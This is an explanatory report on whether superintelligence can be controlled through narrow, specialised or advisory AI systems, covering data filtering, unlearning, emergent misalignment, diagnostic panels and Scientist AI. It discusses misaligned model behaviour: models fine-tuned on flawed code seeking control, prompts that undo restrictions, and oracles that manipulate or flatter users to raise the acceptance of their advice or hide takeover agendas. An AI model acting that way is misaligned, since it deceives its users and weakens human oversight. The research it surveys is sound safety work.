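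Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn a particular laboratory procedure only from a small set of documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests takes no precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering is better suited to preventing misuse than loss of control, since deceiving an overseer probably depends more on general tendencies than on facts from any one field.

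Deleting whole documents is wasteful, and it misses short passages in documents that are otherwise harmless. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English texts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, aiming to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens. Training then ignored the model's predictions of those tokens, and in one version also replaced the tokens with a blank marker.

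The researchers measured the slowdown from filtering by dividing the computation used to train a filtered model by the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error on medical text. For their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold when they replaced tokens and about 30-fold when they deleted whole documents. The slowdown also grew with the size of the model. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one of them wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Filtered models did slightly worse than unfiltered ones in biology, but no worse in the other subjects tested.

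These results depend on good labels. Even the best classifier had an error rate of 11 per cent against the reference labels, and small increases in error made the filter much less effective. The reference labels came from models far more capable than those Rathi and Radford were training, but a company training the world's most capable model has no better model to label its data. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that the filter misses.

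In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the effect of labelling errors. They leave the unwanted text in the training data but control which parts of the network learn from it. They reserve some of the network's parameters for biology, and examples labelled as biology can change only those parameters. For examples with other labels, they switch the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Uncertain examples can change all the parameters. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

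This method tolerates labelling errors because what the model learns from unlabelled text still tends to be stored in the right parameters. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the parameters reserved for Spanish. In a larger experiment, the team removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of retraining. Strictly filtering the training data made biology equally hard to restore, but it also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The new method slowed training on general knowledge by 6 per cent.

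### Removing skills afterwards

Filtering is of little use to a company that has already trained its model. Unlearning is an attempt to remove a skill from a finished model by training it further. One common method minimises

L = L_keep − L_remove,

where L_keep is the model's error on material it should still handle and L_remove is its error on the unwanted material. Training pushes the first error down and the second up.

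*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can stop displaying an ability without fully losing it. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. An unlearning method that works on outputs could not do better than this. But when the researchers retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because much of its knowledge of Korean was still in its weights. An experiment that tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction gave the same result.

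The remedy was distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies already use it to make cheaper models from expensive ones. When Lee and colleagues trained a student with random initial weights on the outputs of the English-only model, the student was then about as slow to learn Korean as that model was. A student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't pick up skills that the teacher has but never displays.

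The method also worked with teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning, but students of weaker teachers performed worse. In the arithmetic experiment, one unlearning method left the teacher with 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80 per cent for another, and distillation helped less with the weaker teacher.

Training a student from nothing is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation:

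θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN.

Here θ is the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. At its strongest setting, this method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation needed for retraining and required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

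Pruning is more direct, since developers delete parts of the network. They score each neuron by how much the error on the wanted task changes without it, and delete the neurons with the lowest scores. This would produce a specialist if each skill had its own neurons, but Michaud and colleagues found that skills often share them. In small networks that had learned two separate composite tasks, the researchers pruned as much as they could without losing the first task, but a little retraining could often still bring back part of the second. When they first trained the networks with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, they could not recover the second task at all after pruning.

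They also tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, into a specialist in Python programming. With some retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores, which suggests that the model has no clearly separate set of Python neurons. Pruning needed less data than training or distilling a small model from scratch. However, the researchers measured only how well the pruned models predicted Python code and didn't check whether they had lost their other skills.

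Except for the work on pruning, these experiments removed one subject from a broad model. Controlling superintelligence through specialised machines usually requires a model that keeps one subject and loses nearly everything else. A developer could not easily produce such a model by removing subjects one after another. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. They concluded that filtering does not allow fine control over several forbidden fields at once. More aggressive filters also made their models worse at everything.

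### Restricting inputs, outputs and tools

The easiest approach leaves the model as it is and restricts how people can use it, and the weakest version of this is a written instruction. *DUET* (2026) tested a model on 500 questions about a topic it was supposed to avoid. The model scored 40 without an instruction and 4.5 with one. A second prompt designed to undo the instruction brought the score back up to 37.6. A restriction distilled into the model's weights held up much better against the same attack.

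Developers can also put the restriction in ordinary software around the model. A program might accept only protein sequences, return only a list of coordinates and provide no network connection. Engineers can inspect and test such a program without understanding the model inside it. They can also quantify the restriction. If the output must be one of N options, each answer carries at most log₂N bits of information, so a choice among eight bridge designs carries at most three bits. A page of free text can hold a working computer program, but most services that people would pay for need that much output.

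Tools make a model's knowledge harder to restrict, because a search engine can supply what the developers filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training, designed to scramble the model's processing of dangerous material, stopped filtered models from using abstracts supplied with the questions. But none of their defences withstood an attacker who retrained the model and then supplied the abstracts.

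They also suggest that a provider could use this weakness to its advantage by keeping sensitive knowledge out of the model and in a separate database, connected only for trusted users. The provider would have to keep the weights private, since anyone who has them can connect the model to whatever they like. The surrounding software would also have to enforce its restrictions, which OpenAI's test environment failed to do before the July attack on Hugging Face.

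### Why narrow training can have broad effects

Fine-tuning adds new behaviours to a general model but doesn't remove its existing knowledge. It can also change how the model behaves on subjects unrelated to the task.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws and found that the models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control from that work. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The code was therefore not the whole cause. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hand over flawed code without a good reason.

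Researchers have since produced the effect in several families and sizes of model. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a very small change to the weights is enough: a rank-1 adapter, which replaces a single table of weights W with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. The type of bad data affects the type of bad behaviour. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

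The persona study looked for a cause of broad misalignment inside the network. It found a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that were common to bad data from four unrelated fields and were present before any fine-tuning. When the researchers subtracted the activity along those directions throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding activity along the same directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent. Blocking the directions in the weight updates instead of the activity made almost no difference. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more fields made broad misalignment worse.

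Other work also suggests a shared mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their connection with misaligned answers. Three of the top five head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. This is weaker evidence than the persona experiment, because a component can be active during bad behaviour without causing it.

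Training more carefully may not avoid the problem. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that learned the task equally well and left the model better aligned elsewhere. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning also helped to predict which test questions it would answer badly afterwards, so the starting model has some influence on where the damage appears.

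*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the effect is much more brittle than these studies suggest. Narrow fine-tuning did produce misalignment in its experiments. A few good examples then seemed to cure it almost at once, but this result depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They suspect that some of the reported misalignment reflects quirks of the data and the tests rather than a stable change in the model.

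Brittleness would be a good reason to doubt the theory of a fixed "bad persona", but it is not very reassuring to someone building a specialised system. If something as minor as answer length can determine how a model behaves outside its specialism, a developer will find it hard to predict the effect of new training examples. The experiments show that a developer who tests a fine-tuned model only on its own task could miss a serious change elsewhere. However, they used deliberately bad data, so ordinary fine-tuning, for example on good translations, may not have the same effect.

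### Checking that a model is narrow

The Korean experiment rules out the simplest check, asking the model questions in the forbidden field to see whether it fails. A model that lacks a skill and one that suppresses it can give the same answers. Retraining is a better test. Let T be the amount of training needed to restore the skill, and T₀ the amount needed to teach it to a similar model that never had it. If T/T₀ is close to 1, the skill has probably gone, and if it is much lower, the skill was still there in some form.

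Shilov and colleagues' results illustrate the scoring if their strictly filtered model, which needed 92 million tokens, serves as the one that never learned biology. The model with reserved parameters also needed 92 million tokens, so it scores 1. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million, so it scores about 0.14. The test is limited because a cleverer attacker might restore the skill with less data than the researchers used, and because it requires a second model for comparison, which would be very expensive for the largest systems. The largest model in any of these removal experiments had 6.9 billion parameters.

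Developers can therefore limit what a model knows and check that the limit holds, at least in small models and for a subject with fairly clear boundaries. They can check that a model is restricted to a narrow task to the extent that ordinary software enforces the restriction. They can also have good evidence that a system's skills are narrow if they trained it from scratch on data they had inspected, as with a chess program. But nobody has yet shown how to take a capable general-purpose model, keep one skill and verify that the others are gone. A company that fine-tunes or instructs such a model to do a single job, and gives it a wide choice of tools, is trusting the model to stay within that job.

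## Whether specialised systems can match general ones

If a general model is much better than a specialised one at diagnosing illness or writing software, hospitals and companies will want the general model even if it is harder to control. The two are hard to compare because many products that companies now call specialised are general-purpose models with extra training or a set of instructions.

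### What specialisation gains

The developer of a specialised system can devote all of their limited computing power and data to one job. A network that learns several jobs at once can suffer from negative transfer, in which an adjustment that improves one skill makes another worse. Specialisation also works well where feedback is clear. A chess program wins or loses, and a predicted protein shape either matches the laboratory measurement or doesn't. With clear feedback, a program can improve over millions of attempts without a person judging each one.

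Specialists can also use less computation to run. Suppose each task needs g units of a network's capacity for common knowledge, such as grammar and arithmetic, and s units for knowledge specific to that task. For n tasks, separate specialists need n(g + s) units in total, while one general model needs g + ns. If g is 10, s is 1 and n is 100, the specialists need 1,100 units and the general model needs 110. But if the general model runs its whole network for every answer, it uses 110 units per answer, compared with 11 for a specialist.

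Many large models avoid part of this cost with a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token (a short piece of text) through only a few parts of the network. Microsoft's general reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them for each token, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*.

Even so, a specialist can be much smaller than a general model. *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of a Microsoft AI presentation, compares two of the company's models on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 53 per cent, and a coding model with 5 billion parameters scored 51 per cent. These are Microsoft's own measurements, but they suggest that a company with a lot of routine programming to do would have little reason to pay for the larger model.

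### What generality gains

Training one model on many tasks is appealing when g is much larger than s, because most of what the model learns for one task is useful for the next. Transfer can even determine whether a system learns a task at all. Michaud and colleagues' networks learned a hard task only when they were also trained on easier ones.

Real jobs also draw on more than one field. Someone who writes payroll software has to understand tax rules as well as code, and a team of specialists would need somebody to combine their work, with the drawbacks that Ngo described. A general model can also attempt a job that nobody foresaw and for which no training data exist.

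Medical researchers built specialised programs long before language models existed. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, write that such programs had reached expert level in kidney disease, pathology and trauma care by the 1990s. Few hospitals adopted them, largely because experts had to supply detailed probabilities linking symptoms and test results to diseases. Extending the programs to all of medicine would have meant repeating that work in every field.

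### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent argument for specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The four co-authors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks. They want AI researchers to stop aiming for artificial general intelligence, partly because they think humans, the usual model for it, are not general either. Evolution made people good at what survival required. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but a modern computer easily beats him, so in their view he is good at chess only by human standards.

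Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to this argument in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis distinguished general intelligence from universal intelligence, and argued that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but it matters little for control, because a machine as broad as a human could understand its overseers and plan against them, whether or not anyone calls it general.

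Their argument about performance starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method is better than every other when results are averaged over all possible problems. A method does well when its assumptions suit the problem. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it had to learn infinitely many. Both points count against a machine that can do anything, but much less against one that can do most of the work people pay for, because those tasks are finite in number and have language, logic and physics in common.

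Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together helps when the tasks share a structure. They give folding proteins and folding laundry as an example of tasks that don't, and expect a system that does both to be worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it specialises internally, for example by routing each task to a different part of the network. But such a network is still a single system with many skills, and it has no handover between systems at which a person could inspect the work.

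They propose replacing general intelligence with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They suggest that promising routes include self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which let a system predict the results of an action before taking it.

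An SAI system is not specialised in the sense that control requires. The definition of SAI covers tasks that humans can do, which include deceiving people, breaking into computers and planning a campaign. For control, a narrow model should need a lot of retraining to learn a missing skill, but SAI researchers would be trying to minimise that retraining. The system might be an expert in only one field at a given time, but its overseers could not rely on it staying limited to that field.

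Developers could make the idea safer by keeping the fast learner in the laboratory and releasing only specialist systems that no longer learn. This would resemble Drexler's services that develop other services. But the definition of SAI does not require this, and Goldfeder and colleagues base their argument on performance. They require a goal for AI research to be feasible, consistent and measurable, but do not require the resulting system to be controllable.

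### Humanist superintelligence and its medical example

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues for specialised systems on grounds of control. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI and limited the size of the models it could train. Once free of those terms, Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November 2025.

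In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) described the team's aim as very advanced AI that stays in the service of people. He wanted systems that tend to be specific to one domain, with real restrictions on their autonomy. He wrote that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He argued that a series of superintelligences for particular domains would pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges".

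His main example was the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which Microsoft had built to diagnose difficult medical cases. He said it was 85 per cent accurate and called it a narrower, domain-specific form of superintelligence, but the research behind it describes a different kind of system.

Nori and colleagues tested the system on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, a doctor or an AI system starts with a two- or three-sentence summary and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file reveals only the findings they ask for. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and the researchers add up the estimated cost of visits and tests.

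MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and procedures for a general-purpose language model. The model plays five doctors in turn. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading theory. A fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. Microsoft did not change the model's weights, and it got its best results with o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI.

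| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors, on 56 of the cases | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With a short prompt and no panel, o3 came within seven percentage points of the best result. The panel helped more by saving money. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. By itself, o3 focused on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. The panel began by asking the patient about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

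Suleyman also wrote that doctors "max out at about 20%", but that was their average, and the best of them reached 41 per cent. He wrote that doctors need many more expensive tests, but the version of MAI-DxO with 85.5 per cent accuracy cost more than twice as much per case as the doctors did. The cheaper version cost about a fifth less than the doctors and was still far more accurate.

The doctors were also at a disadvantage because they were all generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists, and the researchers asked them not to use search engines or other reference material. None of the cases involved a healthy patient, so the study could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes MAI-DxO as a research demonstration that is not approved for clinical use.

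Nori and colleagues attribute MAI-DxO's performance to its breadth. Medicine is too large for one person to master, so doctors become either generalists or specialists, but a frontier model can combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. MAI-DxO is therefore good evidence that a well-organised general model can diagnose difficult cases, but almost no evidence about whether a model confined to medicine could do the same.

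The diagnostic panel also does little to support Suleyman's claim about containment, because only its permitted task is narrow. A hospital could use ordinary software to limit the panel to asking questions, ordering tests and making diagnoses, but the o3 model playing the doctors would still have all its other skills.

### What Microsoft has built since

Microsoft has released many specialised products since then, but it has also built general models. In June 2026 it announced seven models for images, speech, transcription, coding and general reasoning. Jungco (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI CEO* that Suleyman regarded their capabilities as building blocks for future superintelligence systems. If Microsoft combines these capabilities in one system, the limits on each model will no longer restrict what the whole system can do.

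The company also lets customers adapt its models to their own work. It builds reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and receives a score. Microsoft AI claims that a model trained in this way for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and that one trained on tasks from the consulting firm McKinsey beat GPT-5.5 on quality. It also claims that both cost up to ten times less, but according to a footnote, this saving is a projection from list prices. Microsoft is also developing a health model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, which may eventually be a better test of Suleyman's medical example than MAI-DxO was.

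By August 2026 Ali Farhadi was leading Microsoft's superintelligence team. Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) describes Farhadi's plan as building frontier models and tuning them for particular industries. In November, Microsoft AI introduced a cybersecurity model that it said beat GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, at less than 2 per cent of the cost per task (*Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026). Punto Informatico's *Microsoft annuncia sette modelli AI* (2026) adds that Microsoft trained the model on its own security data to find software vulnerabilities and write fixes. The result comes from one benchmark, and it would understate what GPT-6 Astra can do if that model was running with safeguards that refuse hacking work.

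Other parts of Microsoft's work fit the 2025 proposal less well. On the day the team launched, Suleyman said in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement and that Microsoft was pursuing it too. A system that extends its own abilities is hard to keep within one domain. In October 2026 he told staff that Microsoft had used a quarter of the computing power to train a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. Such a base model is general by design. The Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) places Microsoft among the companies trying to build AI that is better than the best humans at all tasks, though Microsoft believes it can keep such a system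 aligned and under control.

Microsoft now relies partly on how its models behave. In September 2026 it opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for them, and the draft commits the models to accept human intervention and shutdown, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’*. This commitment may be valuable, but it is a form of alignment, which a specialised system such as a chess program does not need to keep it from resisting shutdown.

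### Proteins, chess, mathematics and programming

Predicting protein structure is the clearest success for specialisation. In a blind international assessment in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. The problem suits a specialised system because its input and output are well defined and laboratories had already measured many thousands of structures. Goldfeder and colleagues still used AlphaFold as their leading example in 2026. A general agent that needs a protein structure can run AlphaFold, so it has little need to learn to predict structures itself.

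Specialised programs passed the best human chess players decades ago. In August 2025, o3 won a chess tournament for general-purpose language models, and Carlsen, who was commentating, put its strength at roughly 1200 on the Elo scale. His own peak rating was 2882. On that scale, a player who is D points weaker can expect a score of

1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, or about one point in 16,000 games for a gap of 1,682. The estimate was informal and newer models may play much better, but chess engines are stronger still than Carlsen.

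In mathematics, general systems had overtaken specialised ones by 2025, but not by much. Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. In 2025, a version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental general model from OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. The mathematical AI company Harmonic announced that its specialised system had also solved five of the 2025 problems, with proofs that a computer could check.

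By late 2026 general models were working on far harder mathematics. TechRadar reports that a mathematician at Anthropic believed he had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, with help from an unreleased version of Claude. Other mathematicians had not yet accepted the proof. Even if it holds, a person and a machine produced it together, and a specialised prover might have helped as much.

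OpenAI made a more direct comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It tuned its general model o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and added hand-written strategies for generating and selecting programs. This system, o1-ioi, scored 213 points under contest rules, around the middle of the human field. It reached the gold-medal range only with 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. The later general model o3 scored about 396 on the same problems, enough for gold, with 50 submissions and no strategies written for the contest.

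The closest evidence from 2026 concerns ordinary software work rather than contests. Microsoft AI claims that its coding model MAI Code 2 reaches 98 per cent of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 per cent of the price, and 96 per cent of the quality of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5 per cent of the price. That is a very good bargain for routine work. But a model can do well on average and still fail on the hardest problems, where a lower price doesn't help.

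None of these comparisons isolates the effect of generality. The general models that won in mathematics and programming were newer than the specialised systems they beat, so part of their advantage came from a year of progress in training methods. They had also been trained heavily on mathematics and code, where a program can check many answers automatically. And o1-ioi was itself a general model with extra tuning, so its defeat shows that hand-written strategies became outdated, but is weaker evidence about models trained on a single field.

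### What a ban on general systems would cost

How much people would lose depends on what the ban covers. A loose rule might let companies train a general base model as long as they released only versions tuned for one job. On Microsoft's figures, people would then lose little in routine coding and office work, and would often save money. They would lose more in jobs that cross several fields. Such a rule would also improve control only to a limited extent, because tuning a general model does not remove its other skills.

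A strict rule would forbid the general base model as well, so developers would have to train each specialist only on data from its own field. They could still build protein predictors and chess engines, and probably also systems for transcription and other tasks with plenty of data and a clear measure of success. Programming assistants would get worse, because they have to understand requests in ordinary language about subjects other than code. AI for difficult medical diagnosis would probably be delayed while developers built systems for one specialty after another and found ways to combine them. The greatest losses would be in open-ended research, strategy and one-off jobs, which have little training data of their own and no agreed way to score an answer.

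The evidence is firm for proteins and chess, where the specialists already exist, but much weaker for everything else. Most of the specialists that now compete with general models in language and coding began as general models, so their scores are weak evidence of how a strict rule would work. The o3 result shows that a general model can diagnose difficult cases, but that study did not test a model trained only on medicine. A fair test would train a specialist without a general base and compare it with a general model trained in the same year with the same amount of compute. Developers have little commercial reason to run that test in a field where they can adapt a general model cheaply, so estimates of the delay in medicine or programming are mostly guesswork.

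## Systems that advise but do not act

General-purpose models are hard to make narrow, and in many jobs people want their breadth. Developers could keep that breadth but limit the models to giving advice. Such a system would answer questions, make forecasts or recommend plans, and people would decide what to do. In terms of Aguirre's three properties, it would have high generality and intelligence but little autonomy. But advice changes what people do, so a system that only advises can still have large effects.

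### Tools and oracles

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligent agents. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected a safer kind of system, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person could but only displays them, leaving the driver free to ignore them. A tool and an agent both work out which action would do best on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, whereas the tool explains it to the user, along with its likely consequences and other good options.

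Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied in June that explaining the result is much harder than it sounds. A driver cares about only a few properties of a route, so a small screen can show them all. A plan for curing a disease would have countless consequences, and any summary would omit nearly all of them. To choose what to include, the program would need a good model of what people care about, and giving a machine such a model is a large part of the alignment problem. If the summary were poor, the user would be approving effects she didn't know about.

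In the same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied a related design, the oracle AI, in *Thinking Inside the Box*. An oracle AI acts in the world only by answering questions. This restricts its outputs but not its goals, so it could still be an agent with goals of its own. They examined ways of confining an oracle, limiting what people ask it and shaping its motives. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

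Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has proposed a third design, Scientist AI. It is a kind of oracle, but its developers would try to train it so that it never acquires goals.

| Design | Output | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | A recommended action, with an explanation | Harmful effects that the explanation leaves out |
| Oracle | Answers to questions | Answers chosen to serve the oracle's own goals |
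| Scientist AI | Probabilities | Errors, and goals that arise in training by accident |
| Agent | Actions | Faulty goals, with the means to pursue them |

### How advice becomes a way of acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses "affordances" to mean the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but completely paralysed, has none, however intelligent she is. An oracle has at least one, because it can choose what to say to people who can act. If it has a goal, it can pursue that goal by influencing what they do.

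An advisory system can cause harm even if its goal sounds harmless. Bengio and colleagues consider an oracle that tries to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions. One good strategy would be to make the world more predictable. For instance, a system that forecasts a company's sales could give advice that drives the company out of business, then correctly predict zero sales every month.

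Drexler argues that the danger depends on how developers score the advice. Suppose a client will take a piece of advice with probability p, and it is worth v to her if she does and nothing if she doesn't. An adviser built to produce results would maximise p × v. It can raise this score by finding better plans, which increases v, or by becoming more persuasive, which increases p. Developers could instead build the adviser to maximise v alone.

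| Plan | Value if taken (v) | Probability of acceptance (p) | Expected result (p × v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |

If plan A is better for anyone who follows it, but plan B is presented in a way that makes people much more likely to accept it, an adviser that maximises the expected result will recommend B. An adviser that maximises the result assuming its advice is accepted will recommend A.

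The same reasoning applies to two descriptions of a single plan. If an honest description of plan A persuades half of clients and an exaggerated one persuades nine in ten, exaggeration raises the expected result from 5 to 9. But an adviser judged on the result given acceptance gains nothing by exaggerating, because that result is 10 either way. It gains nothing by being honest either, so developers would have to reward accurate descriptions separately. They would also have to check the plans. Drexler notes that his rule removes the reason to manipulate the client's choice but does not stop a plan from meeting the letter of a request in some disastrous way.

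The rule also needs careful wording, because people who accept advice may differ from people who refuse it. Suppose an exercise programme is worth 12 to healthy clients and 4 to ill ones, and half of the clients are ill. If everyone accepts, the average value is 8. A description that frightens off the ill clients raises the average among those who accept to 12, so an adviser scored on that average would be rewarded for frightening them off. Developers can avoid this by scoring the advice on what would happen if every client took it. In the study of cause and effect, this is called an intervention, which means working out what follows if somebody sets a variable rather than what tends to accompany it.

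Even a well-designed rule governs only one adviser, and customers choose between many. Drexler extends his worry about seductive designs to advice: if developers measure success by demand, the most appealing advice will win even when it is harmful, much as false news stories can attract attention. A hundred advisers might include some that happen to flatter their users, even though none tries to persuade anyone. If the flatterers keep more subscribers and companies copy whatever keeps subscribers, the next generation will flatter more. The market would then select for a high p even though no single adviser was built to maximise it. Drexler expects the leading concern here to be people who use AI to deceive for profit and power, and thinks that effective countermeasures will probably need AI too.

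### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system must have intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to be a dangerous agent. Their list resembles Aguirre's, but they put more weight on what a system prefers than on how closely people supervise it. A goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another when nothing in the evidence requires it to. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing, while a program that sorts photographs and learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference. It would acquire one if its developers counted mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

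Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, reduce the affordances to reporting probabilities, and have no goals. It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the available observations in terms of cause and effect, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The world model gives each theory T a weight according to Bayes' rule:

weight of T ∝ 2^(−L) × P(D | T).

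Here L is the length of the theory in bits, and P(D | T) is the probability of the observed data D if the theory is true. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, so complicated theories have to explain the data much better than simple ones. Given a question X and a possible answer Y, the inference machine estimates

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × (weight of T),

adding up over all the theories, with weights that sum to 1.

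Suppose two equally long theories explain the trial data on a new drug equally well. One implies a 40 per cent risk of liver damage and the other implies no risk. The inference machine should report 20 per cent, the average of the two. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not reward a network for keeping both theories, so it might settle on the no-risk theory by chance and report no risk. If the no-risk theory were three bits shorter, it would have eight times the weight of the other, and the estimate would be about 4.4 per cent, which is still enough to worry a cautious doctor.

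The world model and the inference machine are separate because describing how something works is often much easier than working out the consequences. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page of computer code, but playing well takes a large neural network. A compact world model can also generate as many imaginary cases for the inference machine to learn from as computing power allows. More computing power should therefore bring the machine's answers closer to the single correct probability for each question, given the data and the starting weights. A system that reports that probability cannot choose an answer for the effects it would have.

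Language models learn from what people write, which includes lies, mistakes and attempts to persuade. Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it. That person might have written it because it is true, or because they wanted to mislead. The system could estimate how likely the sentence is to be true without learning to talk like its author. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder for the system to pursue a plan over time.

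No real system has unlimited computing power, so its search for theories may miss the best ones. Bengio and colleagues compare this search to mapping a mountain range with only an altimeter, since there may always be a higher peak that the surveyor hasn't visited. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least doesn't miss those, and attaching error margins to its probabilities. As of 2025, researchers had tried the relevant training methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

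A theory could also fit the data and contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely, because ten extra bits of instructions would cut a theory's starting weight by a factor of 1,024, and planning a takeover would use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. They add that the threat needs more research. Their argument is strongest if an agenda would be a separate addition to the theory. But much of the data comes from people with agendas, so the system has to represent goals and plans anyway, and reusing those representations might take fewer bits than building an agenda from nothing.

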